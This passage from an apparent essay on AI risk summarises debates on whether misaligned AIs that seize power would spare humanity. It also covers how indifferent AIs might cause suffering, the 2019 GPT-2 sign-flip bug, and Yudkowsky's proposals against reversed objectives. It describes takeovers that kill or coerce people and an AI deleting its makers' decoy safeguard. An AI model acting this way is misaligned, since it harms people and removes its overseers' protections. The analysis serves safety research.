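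Greenblatt replied that he had in mind a concern that claims a share of the AI's resources, however large they turn out to be. He thinks humans have concerns like this, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That seems right, but largely because people treat killing as something one doesn't do and never weigh it against the gain. An AI that learned this kind of restraint could keep it however many resources it acquired. If it instead added a fixed bonus for human survival to its total of paperclips, the bonus would be negligible in a large enough universe. Sparing Earth would take only a small share of the AI's resources, but that helps people only if the AI's concern for them also claims a share, rather than a fixed amount.

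### Ways of caring that leave people badly off

Soares conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences "in precisely the right way", people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that an AI would care in that way. For example, it might grant people's wishes, but in a way that left only the most careful wishers alive and well. It is also unclear what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve, or whether the AI should let the baby grow up.

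Soares believed most people have not worked out what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. An AI could act on what they say they want, on what their behaviour suggests they want, or on what they would want after reflection. Each of these counts as satisfying their preferences, and he expected most versions to go badly.

Soares also doubted that humans are pseudokind by Christiano's definition. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship before they granted its wishes. An AI might similarly pass over existing people for something nearby that it liked better. In the discussion of his earlier post, Soares compared this to humans who preserve the environment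 but redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. An AI that treated humanity this way might end up with what he called a facsimile of it, and he would count that as killing people.

Oliver Habryka, another participant, expected an AI's idea of respecting existing agents to change as the AI thought about it. Modern people no longer act on the wishes of the gods their ancestors believed in, and they don't consider this unkind. Similarly, an AI might decide that "existing" and "preference" were confused concepts and that some idealised human deserved its consideration more than any living one.

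Christiano thought these worries made ordinary decency sound harder than it is. When people see that someone hates their help, they usually try something else. An AI could learn that humans do not want to be murdered without a full theory of what they would want after endless reflection. Soares replied that he worried less about help people hated than about a series of changes in which people endorsed every step but ended up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. His example was teenagers who gain the power to commit themselves permanently to their foolish philosophies.

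Christiano's argument about death is more convincing than Soares's. Not wanting to die is among the easiest human preferences to detect, and an AI with any regard for what people want would probably notice it. Soares's worries about what would happen to the survivors are harder to dismiss. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to expect that an AI with random goals would keep people around and "warp them" in some direction it preferred. He wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude, or whether he would put the chance that people would simply be dead above 90 per cent.

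### Payment from someone else

An AI that doesn't care about people at all might still spare them if someone else would pay it to. In the simplest version of this scenario, the AI expects to meet aliens, some of whom might buy humans or recordings of their brains. Soares finds this plausible, but he doesn't expect it to reassure someone who asks why the AI would kill us.

Other versions involve parties that the AI never meets. In *acausal trade*, two agents with no contact each predict what the other would do in return for a favour, and each does its part because it expects the other to do the same. Civilisations that had built friendly AIs might look after strangers' interests on this basis. In a related idea, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, an agent treats its own decision as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere decide. An AI that took others' values into account could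 then expect those agents to take its values into account.

Christiano suggests a more concrete scheme, in which a surviving civilisation simulates AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and rewards those that treat the makers well. An AI that had really won couldn't rule out being in such a simulation. If it put the chance at 10 per cent and valued the reward at a billionth of the reachable universe, mercy would have an expected value of one ten-billionth of it, about six times what the AI would lose from a month's delay.

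Christiano considers reasons of this kind more important than any built-in pseudokindness, whereas Soares said that evidential cooperation had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. Habryka noted that people can bargain this way only if they had some chance of controlling the universe's resources, since otherwise they would have nothing to offer. Even if such a trade makes sense in theory, the AI has to receive and understand the offer before it has done the damage.

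The buyer also might not want what people want. One of Greenblatt's readers compared the situation to Pascal's wager with several gods. Some buyers might want humanity free and flourishing, while others might prefer an undisturbed frozen copy or a zoo. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people considered about as bad as death. Even so, the buyer would set the terms on which people lived if their survival depended on a sale.

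### Why Christiano still puts the risk near 50 per cent

Despite all this, Christiano gave an AI takeover roughly a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. He thought it possible that an AI would not care at all and kill people incidentally, but most of his 50 per cent came from other routes:

- AIs at war with one another might need to expand quickly or seize what people use. A few days make little difference to AIs as a group but could decide which of them gets the most. Christiano thought this the likeliest reason for humanity to die out after a takeover.
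- A fairly weak AI might kill many people while taking over, by carrying out threats or because it had no other reliable way to stop them fighting back.
- Several AIs might each care a little about people and fail to agree on a way of sparing them.
- An AI might want something that conflicted with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or it might be in a hurry.
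- Keeping people alive might turn out to be surprisingly expensive.
- An AI might dislike people or have spiteful preferences, for which their survival was itself a cost.

Only carried-out threats and spite would count as hostility in the sense used here, so Christiano's estimate is less about ill will than it may seem. It mainly reflects the view that an AI with a small concern for people would spare them only if it had to give up little to do so. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive would still kill them to raise its chance of winning the universe by one in a million.

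Competition could also gradually eliminate AIs' concern for humans. If AIs build other AIs for many generations and the greediest ones spread fastest, using even a tiny amount of resources to help humans might be a disadvantage. AIs could avoid this by agreeing to stop competing, but they would have to do so while some of them still cared about humans.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt tried to quantify the main causes of death, assuming that AIs that had turned egregiously against their developers' intentions had already seized effectively all power. He called the result low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

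He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from their own preferences or because of trade. He sees a roughly 20 per cent chance that this motive would not be enough, because of impatience, competition or failure to act on such a minor priority. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that do not want rapid growth, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

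He estimates that if expansion does not wipe people out, the takeover itself kills about a quarter of them on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. He adds an 8 per cent chance of many deaths, and a 4 per cent chance of extinction, from AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. Altogether, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die and puts the chance of extinction at around 25 per cent.

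In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic. He thought there was only about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He put the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at 75 per cent, if they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. His estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something about as bad to them, rose to perhaps 35 per cent, while his estimate for extinction stayed at about 25 per cent.

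Greenblatt's results depend heavily on his initial guess of an 85 per cent chance that AIs would care even a little. A reader of the Redwood Research version shared many of his intuitions but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, most of it from possible dealings with aliens. Using 15 per cent instead lowers the chance that AIs have a small motive to let people live, and that it is enough, from about 70 per cent to 12. No experiment has measured the initial probability, and neither Greenblatt nor his reader claims to have derived it from a theory of how training shapes goals.

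Greenblatt also counts people as dead if they are changed without their consent so thoroughly that they become someone else, or in ways they would consider at least as bad as death. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, they would all count as dead. This definition is reasonable for estimating how many people would lose the lives they have now, but you can't tell from the total how many would suffer something worse than a quick death.

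### What a tiny preference could change

Christiano observed that because sparing people would take so few resources, even tiny preferences "one way or the other" would outweigh the resources gained by killing them. He meant this as an argument against the view that AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing other goals, but it applies equally to preferences that are bad for people. An AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to the human species could use them to preserve Earth, run an unpleasant zoo or keep people alive in misery.

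Another participant in the exchange asked Christiano why an AI that could have a trillionth of concern for weak agents would not also have a trillionth of some other humanlike preference, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies or exercising arbitrary power over others. The participant thought that, in purely selfish terms, a quick death might be preferable to the result of such a mixture of desires. Christiano answered that he had only been disputing the claim that AIs would not care at all. He doubted that misaligned AI accounts for most s-risk. He also thought training would push AIs toward spite much less than evolution pushed humans, because an AI would gain nothing from spite during training.

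That answer gives some reason to expect the weight on people to be positive. Developers reward AIs for seeming kind and have no obvious reason to reward cruelty. But a positive weight may not be enough if the AI also wants something else from the same people. Another commenter pointed out that humans spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Humans have some real concern for chickens, but it has not outweighed the demand for cheap meat from factory farms. Because chickens are useful, people have kept them in enormous numbers instead of wiping them out as a paperclip maximiser would.

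Slight concern for people therefore makes extinction less likely and the alternatives more varied. Many of those alternatives would be better than dying, and some would be worse. Developers would also struggle to predict which to expect, because a preference to which an AI would devote only a billionth of its resources would hardly ever affect what it did in training or ordinary use. The preference might first make a visible difference after the AI had taken over.

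## How an indifferent AI could still create suffering

People who run factory farms cause suffering on a huge scale without wanting it. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group that works on s-risks, blames economic incentives and technical feasibility, not malice, and concludes that "technological capacity plus indifference" is enough to cause it. Sotala and Gloor cite a United Nations estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk, gives chickens in battery cages as an example of lives so bad that it would be better if they never began.

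A factory farm depends on an animal being the cheapest known source of something people want. It also depends on the farm being able to produce more by treating the animals worse. Sick chickens grow slowly, so a farmer has some reason to keep them healthy, but only up to a point. Suppose that putting 15,000 birds in a shed meant for 10,000 makes each of them 10 per cent lighter. The farmer still sells 35 per cent more meat, so crowding pays even though every bird is worse off. Finally, factory farming depends on the farmer caring too little about the birds to give up the extra income.

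An indifferent AI in the farmer's place would care even less about the animals. Many people dislike animal suffering, and some pay more for free-range eggs, but an AI that gave welfare zero weight would give up nothing to improve it. The AI might not need the animals, however. Humans started with chickens that already existed and still can't produce meat as cheaply without them, whereas a superintelligence might design whatever it needed from scratch. The analogy therefore holds only if using a sentient being is sometimes the AI's most efficient way to get something. Writers on s-risks have suggested that an AI might use people for labour or experiments, simulate minds, or run programs that do its work and happen to suffer.

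### Labour and experiments

The danger that an AI would use people for labour or experiments depends on what it cannot yet do without them. People are sentient, so they could suffer from such use whichever theory of machine consciousness is correct.

An AI that had just taken control might have too few robots to run power stations, mines and chip factories, and would need people to do the work until it had built more. It might pay or deceive them rather than enslave them, since enslaved workers are more likely to sabotage the machinery. The labour would involve mass suffering only if machines couldn't do the job and coercion cost less than wages. Both could be true during a takeover, but the AI would be trying to replace the workers with machines as fast as it could.

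The number of people alive also limits how much suffering this could cause. If eight billion people were forced to work in misery for ten years, they would endure 80 billion person-years of suffering. Many of them might prefer a quick death, but the total would still fall well short of the astronomical scale of an s-risk.

An AI could experiment on people to learn how their bodies respond to a disease or how they behave under pressure. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik suggests that a rogue AI might save specimens and run laboratory experiments before it destroyed biological life. Researchers who experiment on animals use anaesthetics partly because they care about the animals and partly because the law requires it. An indifferent AI would use them only if they made a subject easier to handle and did not spoil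 the result.

An AI would have less use for experiments on people once it understood human biology and people could no longer threaten it. It might continue them if it expected to meet alien civilisations and humans were its only example of an evolved intelligent species. Even then, simulated people would be easier to experiment on than living ones, because the AI could copy and reset them and run them in large numbers.

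### Mind crime

Bostrom used "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. In one of his examples, which Sotala and Gloor discuss, an AI simulates humans in enough detail to make the simulations conscious. It puts them in various situations to study psychology and sociology, then destroys them. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common alien civilisations are. If the simulated animals were conscious, each run would repeat the suffering of wild animals.

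An indifferent AI could create suffering by simulating minds only if those minds can have experiences. Many philosophers think a system running the right computations would be conscious whatever it is made of. Others object that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, and think that simulated pain, likewise, may not be felt by anyone.

For mind crime to be a danger, the AI's most useful model of a person must also be so detailed that it *is* a person. A shop can predict its umbrella sales without modelling anyone's brain, and people predict their friends' behaviour fairly well without creating a second conscious person in their heads.

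Tomasik thinks an AI might need that much detail because of what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. For some systems, the fastest way to find out what they will do is to run through every step. If brains and ecosystems are like this, simple models will miss information the AI needs.

Tomasik also gives a reason to doubt that an AI could make perfect simulations. A supercomputer contains vastly more atoms than a protein, yet it simulates the protein's folding far more slowly than the real protein folds. A computer smaller than a planet probably couldn't reproduce that planet's physics exactly, so even a superintelligence would have to simplify. He expects it to model most of a planet roughly and only the important parts, such as the cells of living things, in detail. These simulations could still contain suffering, because the AI would simplify the rocks and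 weather first and keep the most detail in the creatures that might suffer.

The AI could simulate an enormous number of minds with a small share of its energy. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. At that rate, a computer powered only by the sunlight that reaches Earth could support about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, more than half a million times the present human population.

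### Worker programs that can suffer

A superintelligence would probably divide its work among many smaller systems, some controlling robots and others doing science or planning. Writers on s-risks call these systems "suffering subroutines" if they can suffer. Sotala and Gloor argue that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that this suggests pain may be the simplest way to do so. An AI might therefore build its smaller systems to feel pain so that they avoid damage. Baumann similarly suggests that systems might learn more efficiently from both negative and positive rewards than from positive ones alone.

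However, evolution is only weak evidence of what an engineer would choose. It works by modifying existing animals, and each animal has one body that it cannot replace. An AI could copy a worker's memory to a new machine and give the worker no fear of destruction. Tomasik agrees that an AI might switch off a robot's pain or fear when these got in the way. But he thinks robots that explored unfamiliar places much as animals do might feel something like stress. They might also be distressed when they failed at a task, so removing bodily pain would not necessarily make their lives free of suffering.

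Sotala and Gloor describe how an AI's workers could have mostly bad experiences. They cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who proposed that negative emotions trigger specific responses, as when fear makes an animal flee, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration that build skills and relationships. An AI that controlled its workers centrally would need them to respond to problems but might have little use for their friendships or wider abilities, so it might give them negative emotions such as fear without positive ones such as joy.

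The same question arises for uploaded human brains put to work by an AI or an economy. Bostrom warned that anxious or unhappy minds might turn out to be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploads to work most of the time but be generally happy. As Sotala and Gloor point out, his optimism depends on the assumption that what is good for the workers is also good for output.

How many programs would suffer also depends on what suffering requires. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks it requires a particular kind of self-model, a system's representation of itself. If he is right, an AI might need few programs that have one. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) treats sentience as a much simpler capacity to sense one's surroundings, which need not involve general intelligence or a self. Tomasik has suggested that some present-day robots and programs that learn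 from rewards may be marginally sentient. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) includes even automated stock trading among the systems that might be somewhat conscious.

If very simple programs can suffer, almost any technologically advanced future will contain vast numbers of them, even one run by humans or by an AI that shares human values. Suffering would then be more likely in a far miss, but it would be a poor reason to single out far misses. Nobody knows how to count such programs, or how much each one's suffering would matter compared with a person's.

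### Whether a weaker AI would cause more suffering

One writer argued in March 2026 that, among misaligned AIs that succeed in defeating humanity, one that is barely superhuman when it turns against humans would probably cause more suffering than one that is far stronger. If so, the common assumption that the most capable misaligned AI would be the worst is wrong about suffering.

First, an indifferent AI could cause suffering if it had to fight humans for a long time. A very strong AI, perhaps with advanced nanotechnology, might kill everyone within hours or days, before most people understood what was happening. A weaker one would need cruder methods and more time, and people would suffer during the war.

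The writer puts more emphasis on what the AI would still need from living beings. Humans raise animals for meat and leather because they can't yet make substitutes that are as good and as cheap. They breed dogs into shapes that cause chronic pain because they can't get quite the companionship or appearance they want any other way. A weaker AI might likewise depend on humans for labour, or for whatever its training had taught it to like about them. A much stronger AI could build a machine to do the labour and an artificial substitute for human company.

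On this view, suffering first rises with capability and then falls. The danger is greatest when an AI can defeat humanity but still needs humans. Even someone who expected alignment to fail would therefore have a reason to delay the failure until AIs were stronger.

One objection is that a weaker AI might lose, and its failed rebellion could serve as a warning shot, an incident alarming enough to make governments and developers prevent worse ones. The writer accepts this but says that it concerns a different case, since the argument assumes that the AI wins. Anyone deciding what to do has to consider both cases. Suppose a weak AI wins half the time and causes ten units of suffering when it does, while a strong one wins 95 per cent of the time and causes one unit. The weak AI causes more expected suffering (5 units versus 0.95), but the strong one is nearly twice as likely to take over. If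 warning shots also prevented later takeovers, the weak AI might be preferable even for someone who cared only about suffering.

Another objection is that some AIs might want people to suffer, however strong those AIs were. The writer replied that such an AI's starting strength would hardly matter, because a weak one would grow strong and then cause as much suffering as one that started strong.

This reply also weakens the original argument. An *indifferent* AI that started out weak would grow strong too, and should then behave much like one that had been strong all along. Its initial weakness would affect the people alive during the takeover, but would not obviously change how many minds it created over the following billions of years. A stronger AI could also run more detailed simulations, so mind crime might increase with capability while forced labour declined. The March 2026 argument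 is fairly convincing about what would happen to living people, but it provides little evidence about suffering on an astronomical scale.

The substitutes might be sentient too. A digging machine that replaces a human miner needs no inner life, but it is harder to be sure about something built to talk, react and show affection like a person. If the AI wanted a close imitation of a human mind, improving the imitation might bring the suffering back. An AI that wanted this would also be closer to human values than a paperclip maximiser.

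### Whether an efficient AI would remove the suffering

The main objection to all these routes is that suffering is rarely part of the most efficient design. Sotala and Gloor cite an essay by Ben West, who argues that people who cause suffering are usually "not evil, just lazy". People keep factory farms because they are the cheapest way to produce meat, and would give them up if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines have also reduced the demand for slaves and forced labour. An AI under the same pressure to be efficient might stop using sentient beings too.

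The philosopher Susan Schneider makes a related argument that a superintelligence already expert at everything might have no use for consciousness. Humans need conscious attention mostly to learn unfamiliar tasks, and an experienced driver needs very little of it on a familiar road. Tomasik is somewhat sympathetic to this argument, but he thinks searching a vast database might resemble what a conscious brain does. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he imagines that simple agents following a fixed routine could do most of the work in a paperclip factory, with a few intelligent robots supervising them. The simple agents would have few accidents, no predators and no hunger.

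The objection is convincing for mass production. A paperclip maximiser would turn most of its matter into paperclips, which don't suffer, and it would have strong reason to simplify the machinery that made them.

But efficiency has often increased suffering before reducing it, if it reduced it at all. Factory farms replaced less crowded farms because they were more efficient. Sotala and Gloor note that advances in seafaring made possible the transatlantic slave trade, in which ships carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery. West concedes that a desire for efficiency could still lead to suffering, for example in game worlds filled with sentient characters. An efficient agent removes suffering when doing so saves resources, but it may already have caused a great deal by then.

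Some suffering might also make a system no less efficient, so a designer who cared only about efficiency would have no reason to remove it. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0 for an ordinary step and −1 for a collision. If its designer adds 10 to every reward, the robot gets 10 for an ordinary step and 9 for a collision. In a task with a fixed number of steps, this raises the total for every plan equally, so the robot makes the same choices as before. If a reward of −1 felt bad and a reward of 9 didn't, the designer could remove the suffering without changing the robot's behavior. Nobody knows whether feelings work like this, but the philosopher David Pearce has proposed something similar for living minds, which he thinks could be motivated entirely by "gradients of bliss".

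A designer who cared about the robot would make the change just in case, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to. Gloor goes further and argues that an AI with no preference against suffering would create minds that suffer if doing so helped its goals even slightly.

The efficiency objection is weakest for simulations that an AI runs to get information. If an AI wants to know how a frightened person will behave, a model that cannot be frightened may give the wrong answer. There are many ways to make the same paperclip, but an accurate model has to reproduce the features that affect the result. The AI could avoid the suffering only by finding a way to predict a frightened person's behavior without creating fear. It might well find one, but its only reason to look would be to save computing power.

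How many such simulations an AI would run depends partly on what else it could do with its resources. A paperclip maximiser gives up paperclips whenever it uses matter for computing, so it would stop once further research would gain it fewer paperclips than it gave up. Gloor contrasts it with a "paperclip protector", which cares only about keeping one paperclip safe. The protector needs almost no resources for the paperclip itself, so it could devote whole galaxies to predicting and preparing for threats to that paperclip.

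An AI that had taken control of its own reward signal would be in much the same position, and Gloor thinks this makes such failures worse in terms of suffering. He adds that a protector might be easier to bargain with, and could agree to pursue someone else's goals in exchange for its paperclip's safety. Even so, an AI whose goal takes few resources to satisfy could cause a lot of suffering.

### Whether a far miss is merely deadly

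In his Reducing Suffering essay on near misses, Tomasik observes that a paperclip maximiser would have no intrinsic inhibition against simulating people and animals in unbearable pain if the simulations helped it. A near miss, such as an AI that tried to create happy minds but got them slightly wrong, might fill space with anxious and depressed creatures. But it might still have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agony, like torture or being eaten alive. This is one reason Tomasik does not think near misses are obviously worse overall than a paperclip maximiser.

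In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he tries to compare a rogue AI with a human-inspired one, whose future would reflect human values. He calls his figures made up and says they have huge error bars. The units are arbitrary, and a negative number means suffering caused.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering in workers and other subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
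| Extreme behaviour that humans would avoid | −10 | — |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | — | −100 |
| Preserving or simulating nature | — | −3.2 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | — | −15 |
| Ways to enlarge the physical universe | −100 | −70 |
| Ways to reduce suffering not yet imagined | — | +50 |

The figures add up to −210 for the rogue AI and about −228 for the human-inspired one. Nearly half of the first total comes from the possibility that an AI could alter physics to make more universe, which is much more speculative than the rest. The totals are not enough to tell which future would contain more suffering, and they leave out happiness, which would presumably be much more common in the human-inspired future. Still, they give someone who worries mainly about suffering a reason not to assume that an AI with goals far from human values would cause none.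 Tomasik expects four times as much suffering from a rogue AI's research as from its workers, which fits the idea that making an AI's operations efficient would reduce suffering more among workers than among simulated subjects.

The claim that a far miss "merely kills us" is therefore better supported for people alive at the time than for everything that follows. A capable paperclip maximiser would have little reason to keep people alive for long. It could still create far more suffering than Earth has ever contained if simulated minds can suffer, its research requires simulating minds in detail, and it finds no method that uses fewer resources. None of these conditions is absurd, but there is no good evidence of how likely all three are to hold.

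In the earlier example, tormenting everyone came last because it used up a thousand paperclips and gained the AI nothing. If the AI learned enough from the torment to make 2,000 more paperclips, that plan would come first, with a net gain of 1,000 paperclips compared with one paperclip for killing everyone. The AI would still have no desire for anyone to suffer, and would end the torment once it had nothing useful left to learn.

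## A reversed objective, from a 2019 training bug to an AI that minimises human values

An indifferent AI would stop hurting people once it gained nothing more from their pain, but an AI that maximised minus V would have no reason to stop, because the pain would be part of its goal. Hardly anyone would build such an AI on purpose, but a programming error can reverse an objective. This happened at OpenAI in 2019, with a system far too weak to threaten anyone.

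### The GPT-2 bug

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues describe training GPT-2, a language model that continues a piece of text. One aim was to make it continue book excerpts cheerfully. A program that recognises cheerful prose is hard to write, so they trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements. Hired labellers read four possible continuations of an excerpt and chose the most positive and happy one. The reward model learned from about 5,000 such choices to score new continuations, and GPT-2 then learned by trial and error to write ones that scored well.

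A model that pursues such a score and nothing else soon stops writing English. When the researchers tried this, using a program that rated how positive a text was, GPT-2 produced strings like "easily easily easily!" To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the excerpt, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The model in training writes y with probability π(y|x), the starting model would have written it with probability ρ(y|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model would almost never write "easily easily easily", so a model that often writes it receives a large penalty. The penalty still left the model some room to change. For the cheerful task, the researchers let the average log ratio reach about 10, which made a typical continuation about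 22,000 times as likely as before. Each continuation was 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the average increase was a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

Then a reorganisation of the code reversed the sign of the reward. By itself this would usually have produced gibberish, because the model would have earned a reward for drifting away from normal English. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues do not print the faulty code, but their description fits a double reversal, in which the penalty changed sign once by itself and once more as part of the total, and so went on working as a penalty. Some invented scores show the difference:

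| Continuation | Score r | Penalty | Intended total (r − penalty) | Whole total reversed (−r + penalty) | Penalty reversed as well (−r − penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Sexually explicit sentence | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Word salad | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

The cheerful sentence has the highest total under the intended objective. Reversing the whole total makes word salad score highest, and then reversing the penalty back to its original sign makes the explicit sentence score highest.

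Explicit text scored so low because the labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if it was cheerful. The reversed model quickly learned to write nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the work, calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". It suggests that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line, could have let any labeller stop the training.

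In the researchers' account, the bug came from reorganising the code and changed two signs. A popular retelling, Writer's video script *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, gets the cause slightly wrong by having one researcher make a typo that flips a single minus sign.

"Maximally bad" is also a little strong. The text was the worst the model could find by the labellers' standards, which covered only short passages of prose. The researchers had added a rule as a precaution, and text that broke it scored lowest. The reversed model therefore produced that kind of text rather than the gloomy stories one might expect from the opposite of cheerfulness. Telling a system what it must never do gives it a description of that thing, which an error can turn into a target. Yudkowsky calls this kind of failure a "shalt-not backfire".

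### From V to minus V

In the Arbital article on hyperexistential risk, Yudkowsky imagines developers who have written an exact specification of human values, V, into an AI but are not sure that the rest of the design works. He thinks this would be dangerous, because a cosmic ray striking a memory chip could flip the sign of V and leave the AI maximising minus V.

Error-correcting memory would probably deal with cosmic rays. In his Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik finds human mistakes slightly more worrying, and remembers solving physics problems correctly except for a minus sign. He also cites a mistake from 2016, when an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked whether a security warning about Podesta's email account was genuine. A colleague, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "a legitimate email", and hackers got into the account. Delavan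 later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". If he had typed nonsense, the aide would presumably have asked again. The reply did harm because the rest of it made sense, much as GPT-2's output was offensive because the grammar still worked.

Yudkowsky concludes that developers should keep an AI's design far from designs that would lead to a fate worse than death, but he does not ask for the same distance from designs that would cause extinction. A calculator that answers 34 to 17 + 17 is also very close in design to one that answers −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. He thinks this approach may be the best anyone can do about extinction, because an AI strong enough to save the world will always be close to one that would destroy it. Fates worse than death are a much narrower set of outcomes. He thinks developers can stay far away from them, and that they are bad enough to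 make even a tiny reduction in their probability worthwhile.

### The decoy W

One seemingly obvious patch is to give the AI the goal U = V + W, where W is a decoy that makes some meaningless event the worst possible outcome. In Yudkowsky's example, the event is a particular long number appearing on a piece of paper. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would cover the universe with such pieces of paper. Everyone would die, but the result would be no worse than if the AI had filled the universe with paperclips. Anyone trying to extort something from the AI would also threaten to produce the paper instead of threatening to harm people.

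The scores below are invented, and the last two columns show two possible errors.

| Outcome | V | W | U = V + W | All of U reversed | Only V reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone lives in torment | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Paper fills the universe | 0 | −2,000 | −2,000 | 2,000 | −2,000 |

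If all of U reverses, the AI makes paper. But a participant in LessWrong's *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020) pointed out that if only V reverses, the decoy has no effect and the AI chooses torment.

Yudkowsky rejects the patch for another reason. An AI able to modify itself would notice that nobody would ever write that number on paper if its own goal did not mention it. Suppose the AI is designing a successor, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the sign of the successor's goal will flip. If the successor keeps W, a flip fills the universe with paper, and the AI expects to lose 0.002 points. If the successor has only V, a flip leads to torment, and the AI expects to lose 0.001. The AI therefore deletes W, its makers' protection against torment, because they taught it that paper is worse than torment.

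The earlier argument was that an AI would protect its goals from change. This case is an exception. Yudkowsky describes it as a rare case of a goal that is not *reflectively consistent*, meaning that an AI that has the goal and thinks about its own design will want to change it.

His amended version makes W about an event that people don't care about but that would naturally happen at least once. The AI then has a reason to keep W, because a successor without it would let the event happen. If the event's natural occurrences would lose the AI one point, deleting W loses it 1.001 points and keeping W loses it 0.002. The weights must be set so that filling the universe with the event scores worse than the worst torment, but preventing the few natural occurrences takes up only a little of the AI's effort. The AI might still delete W after building a simple device to prevent the event.

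The same LessWrong discussion mentioned an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that needs no decoy. U runs from 0 to 1, and X is some trivial feature of the world that the AI can set to 1 or −1. The AI maximises X times U, so it sets X to 1 and brings about the best possible world. If the sign of the product flips, it sets X to −1 and brings about the same world. This protects against an error in the final sign, but not against one inside U that gives the worst world a 1 and the best a 0. A real reversal can also be messier than one flipped sign, as in the GPT-2 bug, where two signs changed in one piece of code.

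### Leaving out fates worse than death

Yudkowsky prefers the more basic solution of never giving an early AI the whole of V, and above all of leaving out the parts that identify things worse than death. He has in mind an AI that carries out limited tasks, which *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* describes as bounded in space, time, and the knowledge and effort they require. The AI would avoid every large side effect that its operators had not approved, so it would avoid torturing people without any notion that torture is especially bad.

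If the sign of this AI's goal flipped, it might neglect its task and cause as much disruption as it could, which might well kill everyone. But nothing in the goal would lead it to prefer torment to other kinds of disruption, so in Yudkowsky's terms it would no longer be a neighbour of a fate worse than death.

The proposal rules out the popular ambition of having the first powerful AI learn all human values. Yudkowsky would still allow an AI to learn from examples labelled by people, as long as the labellers gave death and anything worse the same "bad" label. OpenAI's instructions for the cheerful task did roughly the opposite by singling out one kind of text as worse than ordinary bad writing.

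Two readers of the Arbital article objected. One noted that an AI built this way could not choose sensibly between extinction and something worse, and would not help a severely ill person who begged to die. This is a real loss, although operators could keep such decisions for themselves. The other doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, since finding out whether someone values being free of pain means comparing that state with being in pain.

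The second objection is especially hard to answer for language models, because they learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of cruelty. But an AI can know what torture is without having a goal that ranks it against other outcomes. GPT-2 had presumably learned how to write explicit text from its original training on web pages, but it started writing nothing else only after the reversed reward trained it to. Developers might therefore be able to keep fates worse than death out of an AI's objective even if they can't keep them out of its knowledge. Yudkowsky warns that this might not be enough, because another error could connect the objective to that knowledge.

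### Tomasik's calculation

People who mainly want to prevent suffering could increase it by teaching an AI to care about it, because a sign error could reverse the AI's objective. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that cares about suffering could at best reduce this to zero, but if its sign flipped, it would create as much suffering as possible.

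Let *p* be the probability of a flip. Expected suffering, as a share of the maximum, is *p* if developers include the concern about suffering and 0.000001 if they leave it out. Including it therefore increases expected suffering whenever *p* is above one in a million. If *p* were one in 100,000, including it would multiply expected suffering by ten.

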